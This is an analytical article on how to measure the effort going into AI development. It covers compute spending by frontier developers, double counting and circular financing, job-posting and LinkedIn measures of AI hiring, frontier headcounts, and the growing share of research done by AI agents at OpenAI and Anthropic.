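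Uncertainty about Google and Meta matters just as much. Google owned about a quarter of the world's AI compute, but the company says about half of its machine-learning compute goes to its cloud business, which serves outside customers and also sells Google's own models. Meta needs many chips to choose the posts and advertisements its users see, and outside analysts thought in mid-2025 that this took about half of its compute. Much of the world's remaining compute probably goes to smaller AI developers, to running freely downloadable models, and to fields such as biology and robotics.

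Frontier developers also use much of their compute for *inference*, which means running finished models, mostly for customers. OpenAI split its compute roughly evenly between inference and research in 2025, after devoting a larger share to research in 2024. Its research compute cost about $5 billion in 2024, and half of its 2025 compute bill is about $8 billion. On these rough figures, its spending on research compute grew by about 60%, while its total compute bill grew by 140%.

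At Anthropic the shift went the other way. Tom's Hardware calculates in *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* that serving paying customers took at most 27% of compute spending in the first half of 2026, down from 44% a year earlier. Training, research and internal use took at least 66%, up from about 52%. Spending on these grew almost fivefold, from $1.20 billion to $5.93 billion, while total compute spending grew almost fourfold. Growth in total compute spending can therefore overstate or understate the growth of research, depending on the company and the year.

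The Anthropic estimate is uncertain because the company manages its compute as one shared pool and doesn't disclose how it decides the split. "Internal use" also includes employees' use of Claude at work. Some of that is AI research, such as writing code for experiments, and some is presumably ordinary office work.

Within research, the training run that produces a released model is a fairly small item. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, compared the cost of such runs with total research compute at three companies. For OpenAI they used an earlier estimate for 2024, and for the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai they used the companies' own prospectuses. They estimated the cost of each run from the number of calculations it needed:

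cost = calculations ÷ (chip's peak speed per second × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

Denain and Wu mostly assumed that chips cost $1.50 to $3.00 an hour and had a *utilisation* of 15–35%, meaning the fraction of peak speed they reach in practice. They matched each period's spending to the models released one quarter later. Final training runs made up 9.6% of research compute spending at OpenAI, 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax.

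MiniMax's figure depends heavily on the uncertain cost of one video model, Hailuo 02. Without the Hailuo models it would be about 12%, but that is too low because total spending would still include the research behind them. The percentages are also shares of spending, and final runs probably account for a larger share of the computation, because chips sit idle more often during experiments.

Developers spend the other 80–90% on other parts of development: small-scale experiments, generating training data and models they never release. A series that tracks only the cost of training well-known models therefore leaves out most of the cost of developing them.

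If the five developers used 38% of the world's AI compute and each devoted half of its compute to research, as OpenAI did, then frontier research used about 19% of the total and final training runs used between 2% and 4%. This rough estimate ignores research at other companies and treats shares of spending as shares of compute. Still, the assumptions would have to be very different for frontier research to have been the main use of AI chips in 2025.

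### Research costs other than compute

Developing models also takes people, data and office space. Epoch AI broke down the 2025 expenses of Anthropic, MiniMax and Z.ai, using leaked projections for Anthropic and prospectuses for the other two. Research compute made up 42% of expenses at Anthropic, 45% at MiniMax and 59% at Z.ai. Staff costs were 15% at MiniMax and 23% at Z.ai. Anthropic's projections don't list staff costs separately, but all expenses other than compute, including staff, came to about 30%.

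All three companies therefore spent more on compute for research than on their entire staff. This weakens the case for measuring AI effort by wages or headcount alone, at least at companies that train large models.

The US Census Bureau asks companies what they spend on research and development in its Business Enterprise Research and Development Survey. The survey can capture research that companies fund internally. But the Bureau has to keep each company's answers confidential, so its published totals cannot show what any one developer spends. A figure for AI research would also depend on how each company distinguished AI from other software.

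### Following one dollar

Private investment, compute bills and capex all measure something real, but they overlap. Suppose an investor buys $1 of new shares in Anthropic, which uses it to rent compute from Amazon:

| Payment | Where it appears |
|---|---|
| An investor pays Anthropic $1 for new shares | Private investment |
| Anthropic pays Amazon $1 for computing time | Anthropic's compute bill, Amazon's revenue |
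| Amazon pays $1 for chips and servers | Amazon's capex, its suppliers' revenue |

Adding private investment, compute bills and capex together can count the same dollar three times. If an investor puts $1 into an AI company, the company spends it on compute, and the compute provider spends it on chips and data centres, the total is $3, although only $1 came from outside. Adding the suppliers' sales as well would make it $4.

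In practice, the overlap is less exact. Amazon pays for electricity out of the rent and hopes to keep some of it as profit. It also usually buys the chips before Anthropic pays to use them, and earns the money back over several years. The three payments can therefore fall in different years, so an analyst can't remove the double counting by subtracting one yearly total from another.

Nvidia told investors in its annual report for the year to January 2026 that a meaningful amount of its revenue came from one AI company that bought cloud services from Nvidia's customers. Epoch AI thinks this was very likely OpenAI. If so, the same chips contributed to Nvidia's sales, the cloud companies' capital spending and OpenAI's compute bill.

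Two competing frontier AI developers can both spend money on the same data centre, one to build it and the other to rent it. xAI, now part of SpaceX, built Colossus 1 to train its own models, then agreed in 2026 to rent all of it to Anthropic. Anthropic's wider contract with SpaceXAI would cost about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity is available.

The size of the error depends on which series someone adds. OpenAI plans to spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, and Anthropic will spend about $29 billion if its fourth quarter matches its third. Adding both bills to the four large companies' capex would raise the total by about 11%. Private investment in 2025 was over four times as large as the two bills combined, so including it could inflate the total much more. It is safer to use only one series, either compute bills to measure what frontier developers use or capex to measure how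 much capacity the industry is building.

Some AI spending comes from *circular financing*, in which a supplier invests in a customer that then spends the money on the supplier's products. For example, Amazon and Google design AI chips and rent them to Anthropic, and both are among its largest shareholders. According to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic's IPO*, Amazon has invested at least $13 billion and agreed to invest up to $20 billion more, while Google has committed up to $40 billion. Anthropic has in turn committed to spend at least $110 billion with Amazon and about $114.5 billion with Google.

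If Google invests $1 in Anthropic and Anthropic spends it on renting Google's chips, Google has in effect paid for its shares with computing time. Private investment, Anthropic's compute bill and Google's revenue each rise by $1, although no outside investor or customer has put in any money. Circular deals like this make revenue and investment less reliable signs of independent demand for AI, but the AI developer still gets computing time it can use to train models.

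These deals can also explain only part of Anthropic's spending. If Amazon and Google invested everything they have promised, including Amazon's earlier $13 billion, and Anthropic spent all of it with them, the money would cover about a third of Anthropic's $224.5 billion in commitments to the two companies. The rest would have to come from customers, other investors or lenders.

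## How many jobs call for AI skills, and what does that count show?

The most widely quoted measure of how many people work on AI comes from job advertisements. Stanford HAI reports that 2.6% of American job postings in 2025 asked for at least one AI skill. California's 170,881 AI postings made up 17.2% of the national total, which implies about a million AI postings nationwide, out of 39 million postings overall.

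Most job postings that call for AI skills are for people who will use AI rather than develop it, so a count of a million such jobs overstates the size of the research effort. The share of all postings that call for AI skills can also rise even if companies hire nobody new for AI work.

### How Lightcast counts AI postings

The figures come from Lightcast, a company that analyses job advertisements. Its programs visit job boards and company websites and copy each new advertisement. Lightcast's *Job Posting Analytics (JPA) Methodology* puts the number of sources at over 220,000 worldwide, including past ones.

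Employers often advertise one job in many places, so Lightcast removes duplicates in two steps. It skips any advertisement it has already collected from the same site. It then compares job titles, employers and locations across sites, and treats a match within 60 days as a duplicate. These steps remove up to 80% of the advertisements. After 60 days the count starts again, so an employer who posted the same advertisement on different sites every day for a year would add six postings to the total. AI jobs will therefore be overrepresented if they take longer to fill than other jobs.

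Software then searches the text for about 33,000 skills. It uses the surrounding words to decide, for example, whether "AWS" means Amazon Web Services or the American Welding Society, and it finds 13 skills in the average posting. Lightcast classes more than 300 of the 33,000 as AI skills, and one of them is enough to make a posting an AI job:

AI share = postings with at least one AI skill ÷ all postings

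The list of AI skills, which Stanford HAI prints in an appendix, is broad. It includes reinforcement learning and PyTorch, a software library for building neural networks, but also ChatGPT, optical character recognition, servomotors and interactive kiosks. An ad for someone to look after an airport's check-in kiosks could therefore count as an AI job posting.

Our World in Data's *Share of artificial intelligence jobs among all job postings* (2026) cautions that the series leaves out jobs that employers don't advertise online. This omission matters less than the breadth of the list of AI skills. Lightcast compared its data with the official US survey of job openings and concluded that it captures over 99% of labour demand. The missing jobs are mostly in small businesses and union hiring halls, where machine-learning jobs are unlikely.

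### The share from 2014 to 2025

The American share has roughly quadrupled in a decade. Lightcast's *Four Takeaways from the 2026 Stanford AI Index* (2026) puts the 2025 share 55% above the 2024 share, 72% above the 2022 share and nearly 300% above the share ten years earlier. Since the 2025 share was 2.6%, the earlier shares must have been about 0.65% in the mid-2010s, 1.5% in 2022 and 1.65% in 2024. Most of the increase since 2022 therefore came between 2024 and 2025.

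Among the places Lightcast tracks, Singapore had the highest share in 2025, at 4.7%. The United Kingdom had 1.9%, Germany 1.1% and France 1.0%. In the United States, the share rose in every sector. It rose most in the information sector, which includes software publishers, from 7.8% to 13.2% in a year. In finance and insurance it rose from 3.3% to 5.3%. There is no comparable figure for 2026 yet because the series is yearly, and Our World in Data expects the next update in April 2027.

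The rise has not been steady. *What Happens When AI Job Postings Go Down?* (Hatton, 2024) reported that the share of American job postings calling for AI skills fell from 2.0% in 2022 to 1.6% in 2023. Lightcast attributed the fall to several large AI employers, including Amazon, Deloitte and Capital One, advertising fewer jobs. Amazon had also shifted its recruitment from software developers and data scientists towards delivery drivers and packers. A few companies' recruitment plans can evidently move the national figure, so a fall need not mean that employers have lost interest in AI.

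Hatton's 2.0% for 2022 does not match the 1.5% implied by Lightcast's newer growth figures, probably because Lightcast reclassifies its entire archive every month. When it adds a skill to its list, it searches old advertisements for that skill, and it also applies its latest rules for duplicates. This is better practice than leaving old totals alone, as Quid seems to do with its investment data, but it means figures from different editions aren't comparable. Comparing the 2.0% published in 2024 with the 2.6% published in 2026 would give growth of about 28% over three years, while the current data show 72%.

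Revisions outside the United States can be large. In January 2026, Lightcast added new sources that raised its count of Spanish postings by an estimated 8% for 2024 and 20% for 2025. The difference between these revisions raises the 2025 count relative to the 2024 count by about 11%. The effect on the AI share depends on whether the new sources carry a higher or lower proportion of AI advertisements than the old ones. Lightcast says the year-to-year trends are consistent with its earlier analyses, but the American figures for 2022 are a reason to check.

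### Why the share can rise without more AI hiring

The AI share also rises when employers advertise fewer jobs of other kinds. This may be happening, since hiring worldwide is still 20% below its level before the pandemic, according to LinkedIn's *Building a Future of Work That Works* (2026). If a country advertised 20% fewer jobs in total but just as many AI jobs, its AI share would rise by a quarter.

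That is too small to explain the American figures for 2025. If the number of AI postings had not risen, total postings would have had to fall by more than a third in one year to lift the share from 1.65% to 2.6%. The number of AI postings almost certainly rose, though perhaps by less than 55%.

Changes in vocabulary are harder to rule out. The number of American job postings that named "agentic AI", meaning systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, rose from 151 in 2024 to 16,541 in 2025. Companies did not need a hundred times as many people for this work, and some employers presumably used the new term for jobs they would previously have described in other words. Also in 2025, Lightcast added 24 skills to its list and grouped many of the new terms with older ones, such as "chatbot", in a cluster for AI agents.

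The fashion for agents explains only a minority of the growth in the AI share of postings. This cluster's share of all American postings rose from 0.06% in 2024 to 0.23% in 2025. Even if every one of those 2025 postings counted as an AI job only because of a term in this cluster, and all of them were removed but none from 2024, the AI share would still have risen from 1.65% to 2.33%, or by about 41%.

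The much older term "artificial intelligence" may explain more of the increase. Lightcast's cluster of that name, which includes the bare phrase, nearly doubled in 2025 to 1.7% of all postings. That rise of about 0.8 percentage points was almost as large as the rise in the overall AI share. Some of these employers surely want people with AI skills, but others may have added the phrase because other employers were adding it. Magrini (2025), in *Can Job Postings Data Track AI Demand?*, written for Lightcast, concedes that some employers use buzzwords without a clear meaning.

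Magrini also describes ways the count can be too low. Employers may retrain existing staff instead of advertising, or may consider AI skills too ordinary to mention. Few advertisements for office jobs now ask for email skills. If AI tools become as common as email, the share of postings that mention AI could fall as use of the tools becomes universal.

Published analyses of these data can be wrong. Stanford HAI reports that mentions of generative AI skills in AI postings grew by 111% in 2025 while their share of AI postings fell by 5%. For both to be true, the number of AI postings must have grown by more than 120%, and total American postings by more than 40%. The percentages in Stanford HAI's chart of ten generative AI skills add up to about 99%, so they appear to be shares of the mentions of those skills rather than shares of AI postings. Generative AI was probably becoming more common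 in AI job advertisements.

### Hires and skills on LinkedIn

The number of job postings can differ from the number of hires, because an employer may advertise one job and hire five people, or hire nobody. Lightcast itself describes postings as a measure of "recruitment marketing". LinkedIn can get closer to actual hiring because its members update their profiles when they change jobs.

LinkedIn counts members as *AI talent* if they list at least two AI engineering skills or have ever worked in an AI job, such as machine-learning engineer or data scientist. AI engineering skills are those needed to design, build or run AI systems. LinkedIn keeps them separate from "AI literacy", the ability to use such systems, so its definition is stricter than Lightcast's.

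It uses this definition for two main measures. *AI talent concentration* is the share of a country's LinkedIn members who are AI talent. Israel had the highest in 2025, at 2.1%. The other measure compares hiring rates. A hiring rate is the percentage of members who started with a new employer in a given period, and LinkedIn calculates it both for AI talent and for all members:

relative AI hiring growth = (AI rate ÷ overall rate, this year) ÷ (AI rate ÷ overall rate, last year) − 1

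In the United States, the hiring rate for AI talent grew by 9.0% relative to the overall hiring rate in 2025. The relative change was 31.7% in Indonesia and −11.6% in Sweden. A positive value does not necessarily mean that more AI specialists found jobs. If the hiring rate for AI talent fell by 2% and the overall rate fell by 10%, the relative change would be 8.9%, almost the same as the US figure.

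The measure also classifies people rather than the jobs they take. If an accountant who lists two AI engineering skills moves to another accounting firm, LinkedIn counts the move as an AI hire. Someone who once worked in an AI job still counts as AI talent after leaving the field, so the talent count can grow more easily than shrink.

The greatest weakness of counts based on LinkedIn profiles is that members describe their own skills. Nobody checks whether a person who lists "deep learning" has ever trained a neural network. When AI skills become valuable, more people have a reason to list the ones they already have. According to the website The State of AI, the property company CBRE used LinkedIn profiles to put the AI-skilled workforce of the United States and Canada at 751,000 in June 2026, 45% more than a year earlier. That is an increase of about 230,000 workers. Universities and training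 courses may have supplied some of them, but many were probably already in the workforce and had updated their profiles.

Stanford HAI's chart of the longer trend shows only the fifteen countries where AI talent concentration grew fastest between 2019 and 2025. Stanford HAI states that concentration grew by at least 75% in every country in the sample, but this claim should cover only those fifteen. The United States is not among them, so its growth was presumably below 75%.

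### Official statistics and employment records

Official statistics avoid the problem of self-promotion, but their categories don't match AI work. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics counts people who hold jobs, and two of its occupations come close. *Computer and information research scientists* study all kinds of computing problems, including ones unrelated to AI. *Data scientists* include people who forecast a supermarket's sales as well as people who train language models. The Bureau counts many engineers who build AI systems as software developers instead. Data scientists got their own category only in the 2018 revision of the federal classification, so the official figures don't count them separately for the early years of the AI boom.

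Babina, Fedyk and colleagues (2024) point out in *Artificial intelligence, firm growth, and product innovation* that the US Census Bureau records linking workers to their employers do not include occupations. They therefore used résumés from Cognism, a data company, which provided the job histories of 535 million people worldwide and covered more than 64% of full-time employment in the United States in 2018. They combined these with 180 million job postings from Burning Glass, a firm that later became part of Lightcast.

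One study scored each skill by how often it appeared in job postings alongside three core AI skills (machine learning, computer vision and natural language processing), rather than using a fixed list of AI terms. A skill that nearly always appears with machine learning gets a high score. A posting's score is the average of its skills' scores.

This test is much stricter than Lightcast's. If a posting lists 13 skills, and one scores 0.9 while the others score zero, Lightcast may count it as an AI job, but its average score is only 0.07. A marketing job that mentions ChatGPT once would also have a very low average.

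Babina and colleagues then searched the résumés for the skills with the highest scores. They counted an employee as an AI worker if such a skill appeared in the job title, the job description, or a publication, patent or award from that period. Their measure of a company's investment in AI was the share of its employees who were AI workers. They reasoned that AI depends heavily on expertise, so a company that is serious about it has to employ experts.

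Another advantage of résumés over postings is that they record actual hires and capture staff who join through acquisitions (Fedyk, 2024, *AI, Firms, and Workers*). Google did not need to advertise jobs for the key staff it hired from Windsurf in 2025, but their profiles would show the move.

The share of AI jobs grew more than sevenfold between 2010 and 2018 in both the résumés and the postings. The agreement is encouraging, but the two measures are not fully independent, because the researchers used the postings to choose the search terms for the résumés.

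Companies that hired more AI workers also grew faster. A one standard deviation larger rise in the share of AI workers (a typical difference between companies) was associated with additional growth of 19.5% in sales, 18.1% in employment and 22.3% in market value over the eight years. Successful companies might have had more money to spend on AI specialists, so the researchers checked whether the growth came before the hiring. They found no unusual growth beforehand, and the extra growth appeared two to three years afterwards.

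They also used the fact that some companies had long recruited from universities strong in AI research, since before AI had much commercial value. Those companies later found it easier to hire AI graduates, and they grew faster. The growth came with more trademarks and product patents, but sales per worker did not change. AI therefore seems to have helped companies launch products rather than make existing ones more cheaply.

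This is good evidence that employment records can measure a company's investment in AI, but much weaker evidence about the speed of AI development. The study covers listed companies in all industries, most of which use AI in their products and operations, and the outcome it measures is their growth, not the improvement of AI systems. It also ends in 2018, four years before ChatGPT was released.

### Developing AI and applying it

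Babina and colleagues distinguish companies that use AI from companies that invent it, and the same distinction applies to jobs. A hospital's posting for someone to run an AI scheduling tool counts the same as a laboratory's posting for someone to design a new model, but only the laboratory job contributes directly to AI development.

The skills American employers asked for in 2025 give a rough idea of the balance. A posting can list several skills, so the last column adds up to more than 100%.

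| Skill cluster | Share of all postings | Share of AI postings |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial intelligence | 1.70% | 66% |
| Machine learning | 0.99% | 39% |
| Generative AI | 0.41% | 16% |
| AI agents | 0.23% | 9% |
| Natural language processing | 0.22% | 9% |
| Neural networks | 0.20% | 8% |

About three-fifths of AI postings list no machine-learning skill, and only about a quarter list Python, the programming language in which people write most AI research code. The neural-networks skill cluster, which includes deep learning, is more closely tied to building models, and it appears in one AI posting in twelve. It is still an imprecise measure of model-building work, because some of those jobs apply standard methods to tasks such as spotting fraud, while some research jobs may list only "machine learning".

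The mix of AI postings has also been shifting away from development. Lightcast's *Quantifying AI* reports that "artificial intelligence" overtook "machine learning" in 2024 as the most requested skill cluster, for the first time since the data began in 2010. Lightcast has found that most AI postings are for jobs outside information technology and that their share is rising.

The geographic data support the same conclusion. Companies in California received about three-quarters of American private investment in AI in 2025, but the state had only 17% of AI job postings, down from over 25% in 2012. Investment goes mainly to the few places that develop AI, while employers in many other places hire people to use it.

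Far fewer people develop the most advanced systems. If a frontier AI company advertised 2,000 research jobs, the American count of AI postings would rise by only 0.2%. The count could therefore double without any change in the research workforce, and it could also stay flat even if the number of researchers doubled.

Postings for applied jobs still have some bearing on the speed of AI development, because employers that use AI often pay model developers for access. But the developers' revenue figures measure those payments better.

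### Jobs that AI affects

Working on AI is also different from having a job that AI changes. Young software developers are the best-known example of the second. By September 2025, the number of American software developers aged 22 to 25 had fallen by almost 20% from its peak in 2022, while employment in older age groups continued to grow. These figures come from payroll data that Brynjolfsson and colleagues analysed and Stanford HAI reproduced. (Stanford HAI's list of highlights dates the fall from 2024, but the chapter itself gives 2022.)

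AI may be part of the cause, since language models are good at the small, well-defined coding tasks that companies used to give to beginners. Across all occupations, employment of 22-to-25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI fell by about 16% relative to the least exposed jobs. The comparison is between workers at the same company at the same time, so it accounts for interest rates or a bad year at one firm. It does not rule out causes specific to an occupation. For example, technology companies might have hired too many junior programmers during the pandemic and then stopped. The timing also complicates the AI explanation, because the number of young developers started to fall in 2022, while the gap between the most and least exposed jobs across all occupations began to open only in mid-2024.

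If AI is even partly responsible, employment can fall because AI is improving. Better coding models would let companies manage with fewer junior developers. An analyst who treated software employment as an input to AI development would then mistake an effect of progress for a reduction in effort.

If companies stop advertising some junior programming jobs, the share of postings that list an AI skill could rise or fall. It rises if the missing postings would not have listed one, because the total shrinks while the number of AI postings stays the same, and it falls if they would have.

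## How many people build the leading models, and how much of the work do AI systems now do?

Frontier AI companies employ too few people to affect national counts of job postings, but their staff can be counted directly. Anthropic had about 940 employees at the end of 2024 and 5,300 on 30 September 2026. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires* takes both figures from the prospectus the company filed in October 2026. Its staff therefore grew about 2.7-fold a year, doubling every eight or nine months.

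Most published headcounts are less reliable than these because they also include salespeople and lawyers, and leave out AI agents, which can write and test code with little supervision. By August 2026, agents were doing so much work at OpenAI and Anthropic that the number of employees had become a poor measure of either company's research labour.

### Two ways of counting employees

Epoch AI takes the staff numbers and funding figures in its company database from company statements and press reports. It aims to count full-time, permanent staff, which excludes part-time contractors who label data. However, it warns that the sources don't always measure the same thing.

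Market-research firms such as RocketReach, PitchBook and LeadIQ sell their own estimates. They can draw on LinkedIn profiles, surveys of companies and news reports, but they don't publish their methods. In autumn 2025, the two kinds of source gave these figures:

| Company | Yearly growth (company statements and press) | Yearly growth (market research) | Employees (market research) |
|---|---|---|---|
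| OpenAI | 1.7x | 2.0x | 7,400 |
| Anthropic | 3x | 2.4x | 2,300 |
| Google DeepMind | – | 1.4x | 6,700 |

Press reports and market-research estimates of OpenAI's headcount agreed until the end of 2023. After that, the market-research estimates were about twice as high. LinkedIn profiles might explain some of the gap, since contractors can name OpenAI as their employer and former staff can forget to update their profiles. This is only a guess, because the firms keep their methods secret. Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, has cautioned against the higher numbers, which is some reason to prefer the lower ones.

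Estimates of OpenAI's recent growth depend heavily on the source. The company had 770 employees in November 2023. Its staff more than tripled each year if it had 7,400 employees in autumn 2025, but grew by a factor of about 2.4 a year if it had half that many.

The long-run rates of 1.7 and 2.0 are closer together because the market-research series starts in 2015, and two years of differing estimates have a limited effect on a ten-year trend. Even that small difference may not be real, because many estimates give only a month or a year, and the exact date an analyst assigns them can change the yearly growth factor by up to 0.4. The two sources therefore differ much more clearly on OpenAI's size than on its long-run growth.

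Anthropic's press figures were also lower than the market-research estimates, but the gap was closing. This is why the press reports show faster growth than the market-research estimates for Anthropic, but slower growth for OpenAI.

The prospectus provides a check on the market-research estimate for Anthropic. According to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*, the company's revenue in the first nine months of 2026 was $33 billion, up 1,206% on a year earlier, which implies about $2.5 billion in the same months of 2025. Revenue in the last quarter of 2024 was probably below $0.6 billion, given how fast sales were rising. That puts revenue for the year to September 2025 between $2.5 billion and $3.1 billion.

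Anthropic puts its revenue per employee for that year at $1.4 million, which implies roughly 1,800 to 2,200 employees if it divides by the number of staff at the end of the period, an assumption that fits its 2026 figures. The estimate of 2,300 was therefore slightly high, but far from double the true number. If the estimates for OpenAI were inflated, the cause had much less effect on those for Anthropic.

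Google is harder to compare with either company. Epoch AI counts only the staff of Google's main AI division, so it leaves out support staff elsewhere in Google but includes their counterparts at OpenAI. Google also merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other large AI research group, so a series that switches from the old DeepMind to the merged division will jump even if Google hires nobody.

### Researchers and everyone else

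The jobs that AI companies advertise give some idea of how their staff are changing. Denain and Hutcheson (2026), in *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?*, classified the roles open at four American companies in early March 2026. Sales and related work, which they call "go-to-market", was the largest category at both Anthropic and OpenAI:

| Share of open roles | Anthropic | OpenAI |
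|---|---|---|
| Research, March 2026 | 12% | 7% |
| Sales and related work, a year earlier | 17% | 18% |
| Sales and related work, March 2026 | 31% | 28% |

Technical jobs that help customers put AI to use grew especially fast. They made up 17% of OpenAI's open roles in March 2026, more than twice the share for research.

The number of research openings was also small in absolute terms. OpenAI had 21 open roles for designing its own chips, about 3% of its listings, which implies roughly 700 listings in total. Research roles made up 7% of those, or about 50.

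If actual hiring follows the same pattern, headcount growth overstates the growth in research staff. For example, if a company with 3,000 employees, including 1,000 researchers, hires 100 researchers and 900 other staff, its headcount grows by a third but its research staff grows by only a tenth.

Actual hiring may differ, however, because one posting can lead to several hires or none. Postings also don't cover existing staff, so research could account for 7% of openings but a much larger share of current employees.

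The research category also leaves out some people who help to develop models. OpenAI's chip designers may eventually make its computing cheaper, and Anthropic was hiring engineers to oversee the design of data centres. These jobs affect how fast a company can improve its models, though less directly than designing a training method. A reasonable count would therefore include more people than the 7% but far fewer than everyone.

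Companies also differ in which work they outsource. xAI had 27 open roles for *human data* work, which includes labelling the examples that models learn from. The other three companies had no dedicated roles for human labellers, and Denain and Hutcheson say that other developers tend to outsource this work. xAI's headcount can therefore include people whose counterparts at OpenAI work for a contractor.

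Chinese developers hire differently from American ones. *What we learned from 1,604 Chinese AI job postings* (Wu, Denain and Ho, 2026) found only one sales job among DeepSeek's 47 postings. Technical postings at American companies asked for 5.5 years of experience on average, compared with 1.6 at Chinese ones. Part of this gap comes from the many Chinese postings aimed at students, which count as requiring no experience. Among postings that give an explicit figure, the Chinese average is 3.4 years.

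A thousand employees may therefore represent very different amounts of research labour in the two countries. The "quality-adjusted research years" that Brundage wanted in 2015 would account for this difference, but required experience is a crude measure of quality. DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, has said his company hires for ability rather than experience.

Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* now includes a daily archive of job postings at Anthropic and OpenAI. Unlike a single snapshot, a daily record can show how long a job stays open. But a posting may disappear either because the company hired someone or because it gave up looking.

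### OpenAI's agent-workdays

Until 2026, the number of researchers a company employed gave at least a rough idea of its research labour, but it is no longer enough. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August, the company's research organisation was using 3.1 *agent-workdays* for every workday of human labour. Before June, the agents' total running time was still below the researchers' total working time, so the ratio more than tripled in under three months.

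An agent-workday is eight hours of an agent's running time. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* converts the ratio of 3.1 agent-workdays per human workday into 24.8 agent-hours for each eight-hour human day, and notes that it includes agents started by other agents. That is about what a researcher would use by leaving a single agent running day and night, although some researchers run many agents at once and others run few.

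OpenAI counts everyone in its research organisation as a researcher, including managers and people who build infrastructure. Its figures cover most, but not all, of their use of coding agents.

An agent-workday measures how long an agent runs, not how much it gets done, so it is not equivalent to a human workday. If a new model fixes in one hour a bug that took the old model four, the agent-workdays spent on that bug fall by three-quarters, even though the agent has improved. A model that spends ten hours failing at a task adds more than a full agent-workday. METR's time horizon avoids this problem by measuring tasks by the time a skilled person would need to do them.

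Researchers can also be wasteful with an agent's time in ways they would never be with a colleague's. They might ask five agents to solve the same problem and keep only the best answer. That would count as five times the running time of one agent but produce only one solution they use.

Agents also take up some of the human time they are supposed to save. OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether agents had succeeded at researchers' tasks and to estimate how long a person would have taken. Success rates generally rose between January and July 2026. But in more than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours, someone had to intervene at least once. OpenAI left out tasks with uncertain outcomes, so the results may overstate how well agents perform if they do best on work that is easy to check.

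OpenAI sorted its agents' output by type of work, using Epoch AI's list of research activities, which runs from deciding what to work on to communicating results. In January 2026, the largest category was writing research and infrastructure code. By August, the agents were producing more of this code, but they were also doing notably more technical help and experiment monitoring. High-level planning still made up very little of their output.

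That last finding is weaker than it looks, because OpenAI measured output in *tokens*, the short pieces of text that language models read and write. A decision to abandon a project may take one sentence, while the code for a minor experiment may take thousands of lines. Planning would therefore be a small share of the tokens even if agents did a lot of it. However, OpenAI says that people still set the research priorities and judge which results to pursue.

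There is better evidence that agents replace some human labour in OpenAI's internal support. The company's researchers now post fewer questions in one of the main channels where they ask other teams for technical help. Attendance has fallen at several teams' troubleshooting office hours, and one team has stopped holding them. OpenAI knows of no other human-run channel to which the questions have moved. If agents now answer these questions, they are doing work that employees used to do.

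### How much labour the agents add

The simplest way to combine people and agents is to give an agent-workday a value q, measured in human workdays and after subtracting the time people spend supervising it. With 3.1 agent-workdays for each human one, the total labour per researcher is:

total labour = 1 + 3.1 × q

If an agent-workday were worth a full human workday, OpenAI would have 4.1 times as much research labour as its staff alone provide. At a tenth of a human workday, it would have 1.31 times as much, and at a hundredth, 1.03 times. OpenAI's figures don't show how much an agent-workday is worth, so they are compatible with a large increase in research labour or with hardly any.

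Even a value of a tenth would add 31% to OpenAI's research labour, and most of that would have come within a few months. A company whose research staff grew as fast as Anthropic's total headcount would need a little over three months of hiring to grow its research staff by the same percentage.

Simple addition is also too crude, since agents are good at some tasks and bad at others. If agents write all the code but people still have to choose the experiments, adding more agents may do little once coding no longer holds the researchers up. OpenAI similarly warns that the tasks hardest to automate will take up more of its researchers' effort. Whether extra human or AI labour speeds up progress depends on such bottlenecks, including the supply of compute.

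### Spending on agents

OpenAI also measured agent use in dollars. By mid-August 2026, the median member of its research organisation was using more than $600 of inference a day, and the user at the 90th percentile was using more than $7,000. Over 250 working days a year, $600 a day comes to $150,000.

OpenAI calculates these amounts by valuing its researchers' use of the models at API prices, the list prices that outside customers pay for access through a programming interface. OpenAI's real cost depends on the chips, power and other resources needed to run the models, and the list price may include a large margin. The figures are better read as a measure of use, weighted towards expensive models.

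The median also doesn't show how unequal the use is. If a tenth of researchers use at least $7,000 a day and the next two-fifths use at least $600, the mean is at least $940, even if everyone else uses nothing. Total spending can therefore grow much faster than the median if the heaviest users start running more agents.

In October 2026, Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI researchers' spending on coding agents had recently been doubling about once a month. It used *breakpoint fits*, which divide a time series into periods and estimate a separate growth rate for each. This method suits data whose growth rate changes suddenly, but it estimates the latest rate from only a short period.

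The chart of median spending looks more like a step than a smooth curve. Willison (2026), who writes about software, reads it as showing close to zero in February, about $50 a day in April and $150 in June, then a plateau and a steep climb to about $600. dev.ua's *OpenAI revealed how much its researchers spend on programming AI agents* gives $162 for July. These readings imply that spending doubled about every five and a half weeks from April to mid-August, which fits Epoch AI's estimate reasonably well, but nearly four-fifths of the increase over that period came after the plateau.

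Willison's best guess is that the jump began when staff got access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra. If he is right, some of the increase could reflect a higher price per token or a model that writes more tokens for each task. Researchers might also have found the new model much more useful, which would mean they are really getting more help. It isn't possible to tell these explanations apart from spending figures alone.

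Token counts, which are unaffected by prices, also show very fast growth. The median OpenAI researcher generated more than 50 times as many output tokens with Codex and ChatGPT in June 2026 as in November 2025. For the median employee in a legal role, the increase was 13-fold. Researchers were adopting the tools faster than other staff, but the increase in tokens does not mean that each researcher was doing 50 times as much research.

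Spending that doubled every month would grow about 4,000-fold in a year. Growth that fast reflects people adopting a new tool, and it is weak evidence of how fast their research is speeding up.

### Anthropic's R&D Automation Index

Anthropic has tried to measure the agents' share of the work more directly. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, introduced a prototype, the Anthropic R&D Automation Index. The index estimates how much of the company's AI research and development its Claude models perform.

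The index uses a scale from Epoch AI that runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works without human involvement. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains the levels that matter most now. At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4, it completes most of a task from a high-level instruction while a person supervises, which Anthropic describes as AI "leading" the work.

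By this measure, Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, so at least 64% was at AL3. None of the work Anthropic measured had reached AL5.

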